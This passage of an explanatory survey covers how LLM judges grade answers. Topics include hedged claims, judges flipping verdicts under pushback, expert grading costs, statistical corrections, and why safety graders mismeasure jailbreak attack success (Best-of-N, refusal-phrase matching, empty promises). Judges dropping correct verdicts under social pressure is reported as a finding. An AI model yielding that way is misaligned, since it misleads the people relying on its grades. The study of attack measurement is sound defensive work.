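The same answers could therefore score anywhere from 32% to 95%. The loss of conditions from claims explains only part of this range, because FActScore also produced many claims that nobody could check, such as remarks about the conversation. GPT-4o tended to mark such claims as false, while OpenBioLLM, an open model trained on medical text, accepted most of them. When the researchers checked claims against medical literature instead, they noticed that the checker also wrongly accepted claims that had become too general, because these matched many documents. VeriScore had a clean record, but it found nothing to check in about one answer in seven.

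A splitter can also discard the hedged part altogether. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which first removes everything it classifies as unverifiable. It dropped a sentence saying that a technology "could revolutionize transplantation" because this was speculation. From a sentence about threatened organisms, it kept the threats and cut the clause saying that some "may not survive much longer". It also drops advice. Applied to the aspirin reply, it would probably keep the statement that aspirin raises the chance of serious bleeding and discard the advice to see a doctor first, which is useful to a patient even if a fact-checker may not need it.

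The usual quality checks wouldn't reveal this loss. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, compared with 89.1% to 99.2% for three other methods. But if a splitter deletes a hedged clause, the remaining claims still follow from the text. Their coverage test, which checks whether the claims include all the verifiable content, even counts omitting speculation as a success.

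They also measured how often missing context changed the verdict. An LLM added as much context as possible to each claim, and the fact-checking system searched for evidence and judged both the original and the expanded version. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the splitting method and search engine. The missing context included names, dates and places as well as hedges and conditions, so it is unknown how many of these differences were due to hedges.

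Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, keep conditions by storing them separately. Their system records a core statement, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", and attaches qualifiers, such as the year and the exclusion of overseas territories. The checker sees them together but can mark each one right or wrong:

score = supported statements and qualifiers ÷ all statements and qualifiers

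On 157 biographies, these scores were closer to human scores than those from VeriScore and another system. This held for all five LLMs used to run the systems. The advantage over VeriScore was less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Partial credit suits biographies, where the rest of a sentence can be correct even if a year is wrong, but it can be too generous in medicine. Suppose a model writes that doctors might consider low-dose aspirin for people aged 40 to 70 who have a higher risk of heart disease and an increased risk of bleeding. Graded as one statement with three qualifiers, the sentence scores 3 out of 4 because only the last qualifier is wrong. But that error reverses the condition that makes the advice safe. A medical version would need to fail the whole statement when a qualifier that experts consider essential is wrong.

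It may be better not to split short claims. When Liu and colleagues gave an LLM the evidence and the original claim unsplit, its overall F1 score was 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller model the gap was wider, at 87.6 against 83.5. This suggests that a grader could check a long answer one sentence at a time, keeping each sentence's conditions intact, and split only the sentences that contain several independent facts. That would be harder where a condition applies to a whole paragraph.

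### When hedging is what the test measures

In some tests, the judge rates the hedging itself. Anthropic's Paired Prompts, which pairs political requests from opposite sides of a topic, includes a hedging scale from 1 (most direct) to 5 (most hedged). A second scale measures refusal. Neither scale has an official right answer, and a high hedging score isn't good or bad in itself, because caution may be fair on a question about values but evasive on one about an election result.

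Comparing scores within a pair cancels any error the judge makes equally on both sides. Suppose a model's answer deserves a hedging score of 4 when a user asks it to defend one party's policy and 2 when the user asks it to defend the other party's. The model is treating the parties differently. A judge that rates everything one point too high would give scores of 5 and 3, and the difference would still be 2. But the comparison won't cancel the error if the judge gives higher hedging scores to arguments for one side than to equally hedged arguments for the other.

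*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, used Paired Prompts and five other datasets to test how stable judges' verdicts are. It covered nine judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks. The researchers first repeated the request, added a random string of characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. None of these changes should have affected the verdicts, but on average they changed 2% to 9% of them, depending on the judge.

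The judges then received challenges to their verdicts. Some challenges followed a script, ranging from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed. In others, a second LLM wrote new arguments as the conversation went on. The table gives the share of verdicts on Paired Prompts that changed, averaged over the nine judges. On the five-point scales, a verdict counts as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

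| Challenge to the judge | Hedging, two options | Hedging, 1 to 5 | Refusal, two options | Refusal, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 11.9% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
| Counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| Claim of expert authority | 39.1% | 16.1% | 40.7% | 29.4% |
| Claim that reviewers disagree | 54.0% | 31.6% | 69.2% | 50.2% |
| Arguments from another LLM | 64.0% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 64.8% |

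According to the paper's summary, judges changed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback. That range matches the results for two-option tasks when the pushback was the false claim about reviewers. Gentler challenges often changed far fewer verdicts. On one safety task with a five-point scale, a counterargument changed only 2.2%.

These rates overstate how unreliable a judge would be in an ordinary benchmark. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and in a benchmark the judge normally gives one verdict, which nobody challenges. The 2% to 9% figure is more relevant there, and it would probably be lower on a typical mix of answers. The larger figures matter more where a model can reply to its grader, for example when one AI agent supervises another. In the datasets with correct labels, when pressure changed a verdict, it mostly turned a right one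 into a wrong one. Nobody can check whether this holds for hedging, because Paired Prompts has no correct labels.

The judges also differed widely in how often they kept their verdicts on the same items. Averaged over all types of pushback, GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its two-option verdicts on hedging, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet kept 12.5%. A judge that keeps its verdicts isn't necessarily right. The study also found that the level of agreement among judges before any challenge was an easy way to predict which verdicts would change. Designers of a political test could use that level of agreement to choose which replies people should rate.

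## What expert grading costs and how far a small expert sample goes

Benchmark designers pay experts to write rubrics, grade answers and settle disputes. Experts write each question's rubric once, and designers reuse it for every later model. A dispute about a rubric ends when the designers fix its wording. But each new model produces new answers, so experts have to grade again and settle new disputes about the grades.

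### What recent projects paid

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for AI-generated notes from recorded medical consultations. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) had three experts work on each of 872 legal questions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) recruited professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to devise 80 tasks, write the rubrics and grade three LLMs' answers. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) spent far less by having an LLM draft 864 legal consultations from court judgments and two law graduates correct the drafts. Of these studies, only *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) paid mainly for grading, with six physicians grading answers to patients' questions.

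| Project | Expert work | Reported cost | Needed again for a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 3,108 accepted rubrics | 919 hours; 17.7 minutes and $29.50 per rubric | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions | About $154,000, or $177 per question | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 80 tasks with rubrics and graded answers | 10 to 20 hours per task | Only the grading |
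| Zhang and colleagues | Correcting LLM drafts and checking the judge | 98 hours, $1,470 | Mostly not |
| Bologna and colleagues | Grading whole answers | 4 minutes per answer, about $1.70 per physician | Yes |

Hours are easier to compare than dollars because hourly rates range from $15 for the law graduates to $100 for the clinicians. At the clinicians' rate, the 98 hours would have cost $9,800.

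The reported unit costs also don't account for unused work. Shah and colleagues used only 1,646 of the accepted rubrics, so each one used cost about $56. Chen and colleagues dropped questions whose rubrics didn't separate strong models from weak ones, and the final benchmark has 649 questions, at about $237 each.

None of the projects reports the cost of settling disputes separately, but it is probably substantial. For ProfBench, reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement, and their time adds to the 10 to 20 hours. Chen and colleagues paid for three experts per question and then merged their rubrics into one. Shah and colleagues avoided merging by keeping two clinicians' rubrics for each case, so any disagreement between the clinicians stayed in the data.

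Once the rubrics exist, an LLM judge can apply them cheaply. Running ProfBench with OpenAI's o3 costs about $12. Shah and colleagues tested seven versions of their system, which produced 57,610 notes. At four minutes per note, clinicians would have needed about 3,800 hours to grade each one once, four times as long as they spent on the rubrics. Some expert grading is much slower, and each comparison on GDPval took an expert about an hour.

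### Rubrics written by a model

Designers could also save the cost of writing rubrics by having an LLM write them. Shah and colleagues had o3 write one rubric for each of their 823 cases, for about $14 in total, or $0.02 each. They tested whether these rubrics ranked notes in the same order as the clinicians' rubrics did.

Each version of the system wrote ten notes per case. An LLM judge scored every note with three rubrics, one from each of two clinicians and one from o3, which gave three rankings of the same ten notes. The table shows how similar the rankings were, measured by median Kendall's tau (1 means the same order).

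| Version of the system | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

From version 5 onwards, o3's rubrics agreed with a clinician's at least as well as a second clinician's did. About two thirds of this change came from the clinicians' rubrics agreeing less with each other. The later notes were better, with median scores of about 95% instead of 84%, so they were harder to tell apart. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this effect, but they attribute the rise in the last column to better LLM rubrics. If, as the costs imply, o3 wrote only one rubric per case and the same 823 rubrics were used for all seven versions, then only the notes changed and better rubrics can't explain the rise.

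The clinicians' rubrics may have suited the later notes less well. A rubric was accepted only if the judge, using it, consistently scored the note that the rubric's writer liked best above the one they liked least. Roughly half of the 5,797 rubrics passed. Criteria chosen because they separate a good note from a bad one may help little when nearly all the notes are good.

Even the best agreement was modest. With ten notes and no ties, a tau of 0.45 means that two rubrics order about 33 of the 45 pairs the same way and 12 the opposite way. Some of the agreement also came from requiring every rubric to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart. The rankings compare notes from the same version, so they don't show whether o3's rubrics would rank the seven versions in the same order as the clinicians did.

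Two rubrics can also produce similar rankings while rewarding different things, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose all ten notes omit a patient's penicillin allergy. A clinician's rubric with a criterion on allergies would lower every score, while a model-written rubric without one would leave them all high. Both could still rank the notes identically, so a developer who looked only at rankings would miss the omission.

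The study concerns a fairly favourable task because a transcript shows what a note should contain, whereas advice on a contested question has no such record to check against. Canvas Medical, which develops the system, funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of research reports built without expert-written rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its 144 questions and 44,102 criteria, each based on a link between two Wikipedia articles. The judge's verdicts matched human labels well, with a macro F1 of 0.893. That agreement shows that the judge can detect whether a report contains a fact, but it doesn't show whether the report needed that fact. One question asked for a history of early dungeon-exploration games, and one of its criteria required an explanation of how a starting number called a seed can generate a large game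 world. OpenAI's o3 Deep Research lost credit for omitting this, although the paper describes the point as optional.

### Grading whole answers or single sentences

Bologna and colleagues compared two ways of using expert graders' time. A physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B each answered 100 real patient questions, giving 300 answers. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole, and also rated up to six of its sentences one at a time, with the rest of the answer in view. The table shows their agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders guessing at random would use every label equally often.

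| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated individual sentences, probably because they can check one factual claim at a time. They agreed far less about relevance, which depends on how the parts of an answer fit together. The result for risks is unclear, because agreement fell to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. Missing warnings are hard to grade sentence by sentence because there is no sentence to rate.

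The 0.90 is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the sentences were correct and Randolph's kappa, unlike Cohen's, doesn't adjust for how common each label is. The figure doesn't show how well the physicians would agree on which sentences were wrong.

Rating six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for rating the answer as a whole. Rating three random sentences took about as long as rating the whole answer, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with those from six. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend that graders on a fixed budget rate a few sentences for correctness and the whole answer for relevance.

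Sampling sentences works for estimating an average but is a poor way to find rare errors. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a grader who checks three at random will miss it 62.5% of the time. For hedged advice, graders would also need to read the conditions in neighbouring sentences.

Grading by sentence instead of by whole answer also changed which answers scored best. The physician's answers scored 0.78 for correctness when graded whole, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. When graded by sentence, the physician's scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that whole-answer grading favoured the LLMs' longer replies. The graders may also have marked the shorter answers down for what they left out, which sentence ratings can't capture.

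### Correcting a judge's average

Experts don't have to grade every answer to improve a benchmark's score. As the first section mentioned, grading a sample is enough to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity and correct its average for them. Grouping the terms that contain the true rate in that section's formula for the judge's score gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

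Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge in the fire-safety study accepted 62.1% of the answers, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.968. The corrected rate is (0.621 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.968 − 1), or 0.589 ÷ 0.818, which is 0.72. This necessarily matches the human raters' figure because sensitivity and specificity were calculated from the same grades, so the example illustrates the arithmetic without testing the method.

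In practice the judge's error rates come from a small sample, and the correction magnifies any mistake in them. The correction divides by Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A one-point error in the observed rate becomes a 1.2-point error in the corrected rate when J is 0.818, and a 10-point error when J is 0.1.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives error bars that account for the uncertainty from the expert sample. In one example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 30% of a very large set of answers. In this case, about 200 expert-graded answers are enough for a 95% interval 10 percentage points wide.

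But experts who grade 200 answers could simply report the share they found correct. If a judge recognises right and wrong answers equally well, the formula is more precise than that only if the judge is right more than 85% of the time, even in the most favourable case. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of seven judges was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

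### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same sample. It measures the gap between the experts' and the judge's acceptance rates on the sample and adds it to the judge's overall rate. Suppose experts accept 70% of the sampled answers and the judge accepts 60%. The gap is 10 points, so the judge's overall acceptance rate of 62.1% is corrected to 72.1%.

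A refined version, PPI++, decides how far to rely on the judge:

estimate = experts' rate on sample + λ × (judge's overall rate − judge's rate on sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the error bars as narrow as possible, so a poor judge gets a λ near 0 and has little effect on the estimate. For the fire-safety judge the best value is about 0.7, which gives 70 + 0.7 × (62.1 − 60), or 71.5%. The estimate is above 70% because the judge graded the sampled answers slightly lower than the rest, which suggests that they happened to be slightly worse.

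The next table applies the standard variance formulas to the fire-safety judge. It assumes that experts grade 200 randomly chosen answers and that the judge grades so many answers that chance hardly affects its average.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Experts' grades alone | ±6.2 points |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±5.4 points |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | ±4.5 points |
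| PPI++ | ±4.1 points |

Experts working alone would have to grade about 470 answers to match the last row, so using the judge saves slightly more than half of the expert labels. This is possible because the judge was right more often (88%) than the model it graded (72%). As an earlier section described, a judge that is no more accurate than the model can't save more than half.

The margin also depends on how many answers the judge grades. If it had graded only 876 further answers, as many as the fire-safety study has questions, the sensitivity and specificity method would have a margin of ±6.7 points, wider than with expert grades alone. PPI++ would still give ±4.5.

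### When the sample comes from another model

Prediction-powered inference needs experts to grade a new sample for each model, because a correction measured on one model can be wrong for another. If the experts' sample came from a weaker model that was right only half the time, a judge with the same error rates would accept 44.1% of its answers, 5.9 points too few. Adding 5.9 points to the fire-safety judge's 62.1% would give 68%, which is four points too low.

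Correcting with the judge's sensitivity and specificity avoids this error, because those rates don't depend on how many answers are right. One sample could then serve for every model, provided that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested that condition on two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using MMLU-Pro questions whose correct answers are known. The figures are Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

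| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, one shared sample | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, a sample for each model | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared sample turned a lead of about 5 points into a deficit of 33, with error bars that excluded zero. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so one pair of error rates could not fit both. Using a separate sample for each model removed most of the bias, but the error bars then ran from −64 to +53. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead. No method gave a usable estimate with such a poor judge.

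Mathematics is the more worrying case because the warning signs were weak. The judge's J was moderate for both models, and the difference between the two J values could have been due to chance. The shared sample still gave Qwen a clear lead, even though the models were practically equal.

The paper therefore recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with error bars, and saying whether the models shared a sample. It also recommends making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. A designer needs expert grades for each model to make these checks, which removes much of the expected saving from a shared sample.

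Having an expert grade a sample of answers from each new model may still be affordable. At the pace and pay rate of the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study, one expert could grade 200 answers in about 13 hours for about $330. If each answer took an hour, as GDPval's comparisons did, the same sample would take 200 hours.

### Whose grades the correction adopts

All these methods move the judge's average towards the experts' grades, whether or not those grades are right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that the experts agree or have settled their disagreements beforehand. The fire-safety judge's corrected figure of 72% is the share that the study's two untrained raters would have accepted.

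On a contested question, the choice of experts can affect a score more than any error the correction removes. In the invented example of two schools of cardiologists, a sample graded by the first school would correct model X's score to about 90%, and one graded by the second would correct it to about 50%. The error bars reflect only the random choice of which answers the experts grade, so a larger sample would narrow them but would not bring the two scores closer.

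## How grading errors distort measured attack success

Safety benchmarks use the same kinds of grader to test whether a model will help with something dangerous. Researchers send the model harmful requests, usually with an attack (or jailbreak), a technique for getting past its safeguards. A grader labels each answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate is the share of requests whose answers are labeled harmful.

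Small grading errors matter a lot when a well-defended model refuses nearly every harmful request. If a model complies with 2 requests in 100 and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the other 98 answers, the measured success rate will be about 4%, twice the true rate.

### Answers that are easy to misgrade

Some refusals are not stated explicitly. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an advertisement that would persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warns parents to keep detergent away from children. This is a refusal in substance, but a rule that checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" counts it as a successful attack.

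Answers with caveats cause the opposite error. A reply may open with a refusal or a warning and then give the dangerous instructions. The labelling rules in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) count such a reply as a success for the attacker, because the attacker can ignore the warning. On technical requests, they don't count a reply so hedged or generic that an expert would find nothing concrete to check. A grader therefore has to judge whether a reply with caveats still contains the instructions.

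Useless compliance is a third source of error. The model agrees to help and then provides nothing of value, or writes something too silly to do harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2026) describes a request for fake news that a model answered with an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two of the graders flagged the story for violence, and two others treated it as parody.

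Researchers often don't say which of these answers they mean to count. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the rest borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the grader.

### Near-chance results in "A Coin Flip for Safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports some of the worst results for automated safety graders. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models with 100 requests from the standard HarmBench collection. People labelled 6,642 of the answers from 1 (an explained refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and answers rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. Four judges built for safety work graded the same answers: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

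On a set of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, many of the judges' results were close to guessing. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one model's answers to requests sent without an attack. Changing the threshold for "harmful" didn't solve the problem. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

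A panel of these judges would not have done much better. On several requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When three of the judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the fourth would have kept its usual accuracy of a little over 50%.

These errors could reverse a ranking of attacks. In one study's comparison, an attack called Best-of-N, which collects many answers to each request, had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest after. The study corrected each measured rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Suppose attack A scores 80% with a precision of 40%, and attack B scores 60% with a precision of 70%. The corrected rates are 32% for A and 42% for B. This correction doesn't add back harmful answers that the judge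 missed, unlike the one in the previous section, which uses sensitivity and specificity.

The near-chance accuracy depends heavily on how the researchers chose the answers. To save labelling time, they kept only those that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. For example, a judge might grade 1,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful, and flag 45 of the harmful ones and 45 harmless ones. It would be right on 95% of the 1,000 answers, but on only half of the 90 it flagged. Any other judge that makes similar mistakes would also look close to chance on those 90.

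The result still matters because a success rate counts only flagged answers. In the example, the 95% accurate judge would report 9% success when the true figure is 5%. But the study can't show how often its judges miss harmful answers that StrongREJECT also missed. The precision of StrongREJECT's flags is also unclear, because the study gives the number of harmful answers as 1,437, which is 22% of the total, but prints their share as 78%.

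The study used no frontier model as a judge, so it provides little evidence about the strongest graders now available. The labellers also rated whether a model complied, not whether the instructions it gave would work, so an answer labelled harmful could be useless to an attacker.

### Better results when every answer counts

Wan and colleagues labelled every answer and reached a less alarming result. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older Llama models using one attack, which gave 1,040 answers. One of the researchers judged 48 of them (4.6%) harmful. Eight graders then assessed the same answers. Four of these were GPT-4o prompts that asked for either a yes-or-no verdict or a score, with or without stated criteria for harm. The last two columns are calculated from the published error counts.

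| Grader | Cohen's kappa | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Measured success | Flagged answers that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 9 | 8 | 4.5% | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 69% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 0.76 | 10 | 12 | 4.8% | 76% |
| GPT-4o, score, with criteria | 0.71 | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 63% |
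| Refusal phrases | 0.69 | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 60% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 82% |
| GPT-4o, score, no criteria | 0.65 | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 67% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 22% |

For the two models separately, measured attack success ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The eight graders unanimously rejected 918 answers and unanimously accepted 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers.

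OpenAI Moderation measured attack success at 5.6%, only one percentage point above the human figure, but almost four in five of the answers it flagged were harmless. It grades the reply without the request, and it often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

The cutoff also matters for caveated answers, which tend to get middling scores. With the GPT-4o prompt that asked for a score but stated no criteria, measured success was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more out of 5 counted as success. It fell to 1.3% when only the top score counted, the cutoff some papers use.

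### Why the two studies differ

Both studies used Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, so better judges can't fully explain Wan and colleagues' better results. The main reason is probably that they kept the plain refusals, which are easy to grade, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* had filtered most of them out.

Filtering probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Llama Guard 3 made 23 errors in Wan and colleagues' test, so even if all of them were on the 112 disputed answers, it graded 79% of those correctly. By the same calculation, the HarmBench classifier graded at least 76% correctly. However, these answers were hard in a different way, because eight graders disagreed about them, not because they had all fooled one particular judge.

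The studies also defined harm differently. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful. Wan and colleagues required a plausible harmful consequence for milder requests such as fake news, but for weapons or hacking they counted steps towards the goal even if the steps might not work. One person produced their labels, so the kappa of 0.81 measures agreement with a single researcher's standard. That researcher admitted that it was hard to tell whether some claims about unfamiliar countries were false.

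Newer evidence supports the idea that including refusals in a test set makes graders look more accurate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six grading methods on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of which left out explicit refusals. Five of the methods used the same recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, as the judge. On the set without refusals, the judge was right on 85.5% of the answers when given a prompt from JailbreakBench, another safety benchmark. But marking every attack as failed would have been right on 78%, and only 64.7% of the answers the judge flagged as successful attacks were real successes.

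The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It was right on 95.2% of that set, with a false positive rate of 3.9%, so a current judge with a structured procedure can be far better than chance even without the easy cases. This doesn't contradict *A Coin Flip for Safety*, because neither set was filtered to contain only one judge's mistakes.

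### How well refusal phrases work

Matching refusal phrases is the simplest of these methods. The version Wan and colleagues tested counts an attack as successful unless the reply contains one of 37 phrases, such as "I apologize" or "I can't assist". It still had a higher kappa than the HarmBench classifier. The two Llama models probably refused mostly in stock phrases, which this method can easily detect.

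Davis and colleagues tested a rule that checks only how a reply begins, and found that its performance varied with the mixture of answers. Compared with human labels, it had an F1 score of 0.74 on answers from HarmBench but 0.43 on answers from StrongREJECT's benchmark. On another dataset it counted every incoherent reply as a success because those replies contained no apology.

The rule can also miss harmful answers, especially long ones, because its 37 phrases include "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in several paragraphs of instructions. This may be why the rule gave lower success rates than Llama Guard 3 for models that Wan and colleagues had altered to stop refusing. On the same answers, the rates were 76.5% and 83.1% with the rule, and 91.2% and 96.3% with Llama Guard 3. Nobody labelled those answers, so it isn't certain which grader was more accurate.

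Davis and colleagues propose a method aimed at refusals in substance. An LLM sees only the reply and writes the request that the reply's content would answer. For the detergent reply, that might be "Warn parents about detergent". Another prompt produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something different. The LLM then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy in turn and decides which of the two, if either, matches the original. The attack counts as successful only if the LLM picks the reconstruction in most of these comparisons.

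With three small LLMs as judges, this method made almost no errors on refusals. On answers that fulfilled the request, its average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.43 for full answers and 0.52 for incomplete ones. It misses many real successes because a partial answer may not reveal what the user asked for. A low success rate from this method is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Empty promises and word overlap

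*HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) directly tests graders on useless compliance. For each harmful request, it has four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. Of the harmless answers, three are safe, three are off-topic, one repeats the request, and one stops after promising help, for example with "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide."

Some answers promised harmful help but didn't provide it. GPT-4o gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although it was prompted to mark them as safe. When the request was for ways to steal a neighbour's puppy, an answer that only promised a guide scored 1.00, while one that listed actual methods scored 0.67.

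A grader gets full marks on a request if it scores all four harmful answers above all eight harmless ones. It gets half marks if it scores them above only the three safe answers, and three quarters if the lowest-scoring harmful answer ties with the highest-scoring off-topic or useless one. The table shows the overall results and how well each grader separated harmful answers from plain refusals and from empty promises.

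| Grader | Overall | Plain refusals | Empty promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.823 | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| METEOR | 0.765 | 0.993 | 0.938 |
| GPT-4o with StrongREJECT's prompt | 0.750 | 0.945 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4o with JailbreakBench's prompt | 0.730 | 0.984 | 0.506 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.436 | 0.577 | 0.299 |
| Refusal phrases | 0.005 | 0.303 | 0.230 |

METEOR is a word-overlap measure like ROUGE that also accepts synonyms. Both compared the replies with a harmful reference answer and did better than the existing LLM judges, which seems to contradict the earlier finding that word overlap fails on long answers. They probably did better because an empty promise is short and shares few words with a full set of instructions. Recall therefore detects whether a reply has any content, which GPT-4o misjudged.

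The scoring also favours measures with a fine scale. A yes-or-no grader often gives a harmful answer and a useless one the same verdict, while two ROUGE scores are rarely identical. If a yes-or-no grader labels any of the four harmful answers safe, it scores zero for that request. A grader that is right on 90% of answers, with independent errors, would judge all four harmful answers and all three safe ones correctly only 48% of the time (0.9 to the seventh power). This helps explain why refusal phrases scored almost zero here but had a kappa of 0.69 in the other study.

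Ranking answers to one request is also easier than measuring attack success, which requires deciding whether each answer is harmful. A single ROUGE threshold may not work for every request, and a benchmark that used ROUGE would need a harmful reference answer for each one.

The weakness of LLM judges is at least partly fixable. Yang and colleagues wrote a prompt that requires an answer to be unsafe, relevant and useful to count as a successful attack, and it raised GPT-4o's overall score to 0.786. A small model they trained on 300 examples, 200 of them labelled by ROUGE scores, scored 0.896. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current judges may handle empty promises better without special training.

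### False alarms over repeated tries

Many attacks try each request more than once and count it as a success if the grader flags any of the answers. Every extra try gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. If all the answers are harmless and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false "success" is:

chance of a false success = 1 − (1 − false positive rate)^number of answers

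If an attack counts as successful when any of 100 answers to a request is graded harmful, a grader with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors has a 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, chance of recording a success when all the answers are harmless. A model that never gave a harmful answer would therefore appear to fail on about 63% of requests.

| False positive rate | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
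|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Almost 100% |
| 3.9% (JADES in Mu's test) | 3.9% | 32.8% | 98.1% | Almost 100% |

False positives can make an attack that gets many tries look much better than one that gets a single try, even if neither ever draws out a harmful answer. This may help explain why Best-of-N, with up to 10,000 tries per request, fell from first to last in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Over 10,000 tries, even a false positive rate of 0.01% would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. To keep that risk below 5% over 100 answers, a grader would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, far below the best rates in Mu's test.

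The real risk may be lower than the formula gives, because errors on similar answers are not independent. Suppose a grader has a 1% false positive rate because it always misjudges one request in 100 and never errs on the others. Repeated tries would then leave the measured rate at 1%. Researchers can check how independent their grader's errors are by having people label a sample of flagged answers from each attack.

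*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If 40% of an attack's flagged answers are actually harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 40% with one flagged answer to 78% with three (1 − 0.6^3). This makes a reported success more credible, but the extra answers add nothing if the grader makes the same mistake on all three.

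### When graders understate attack success

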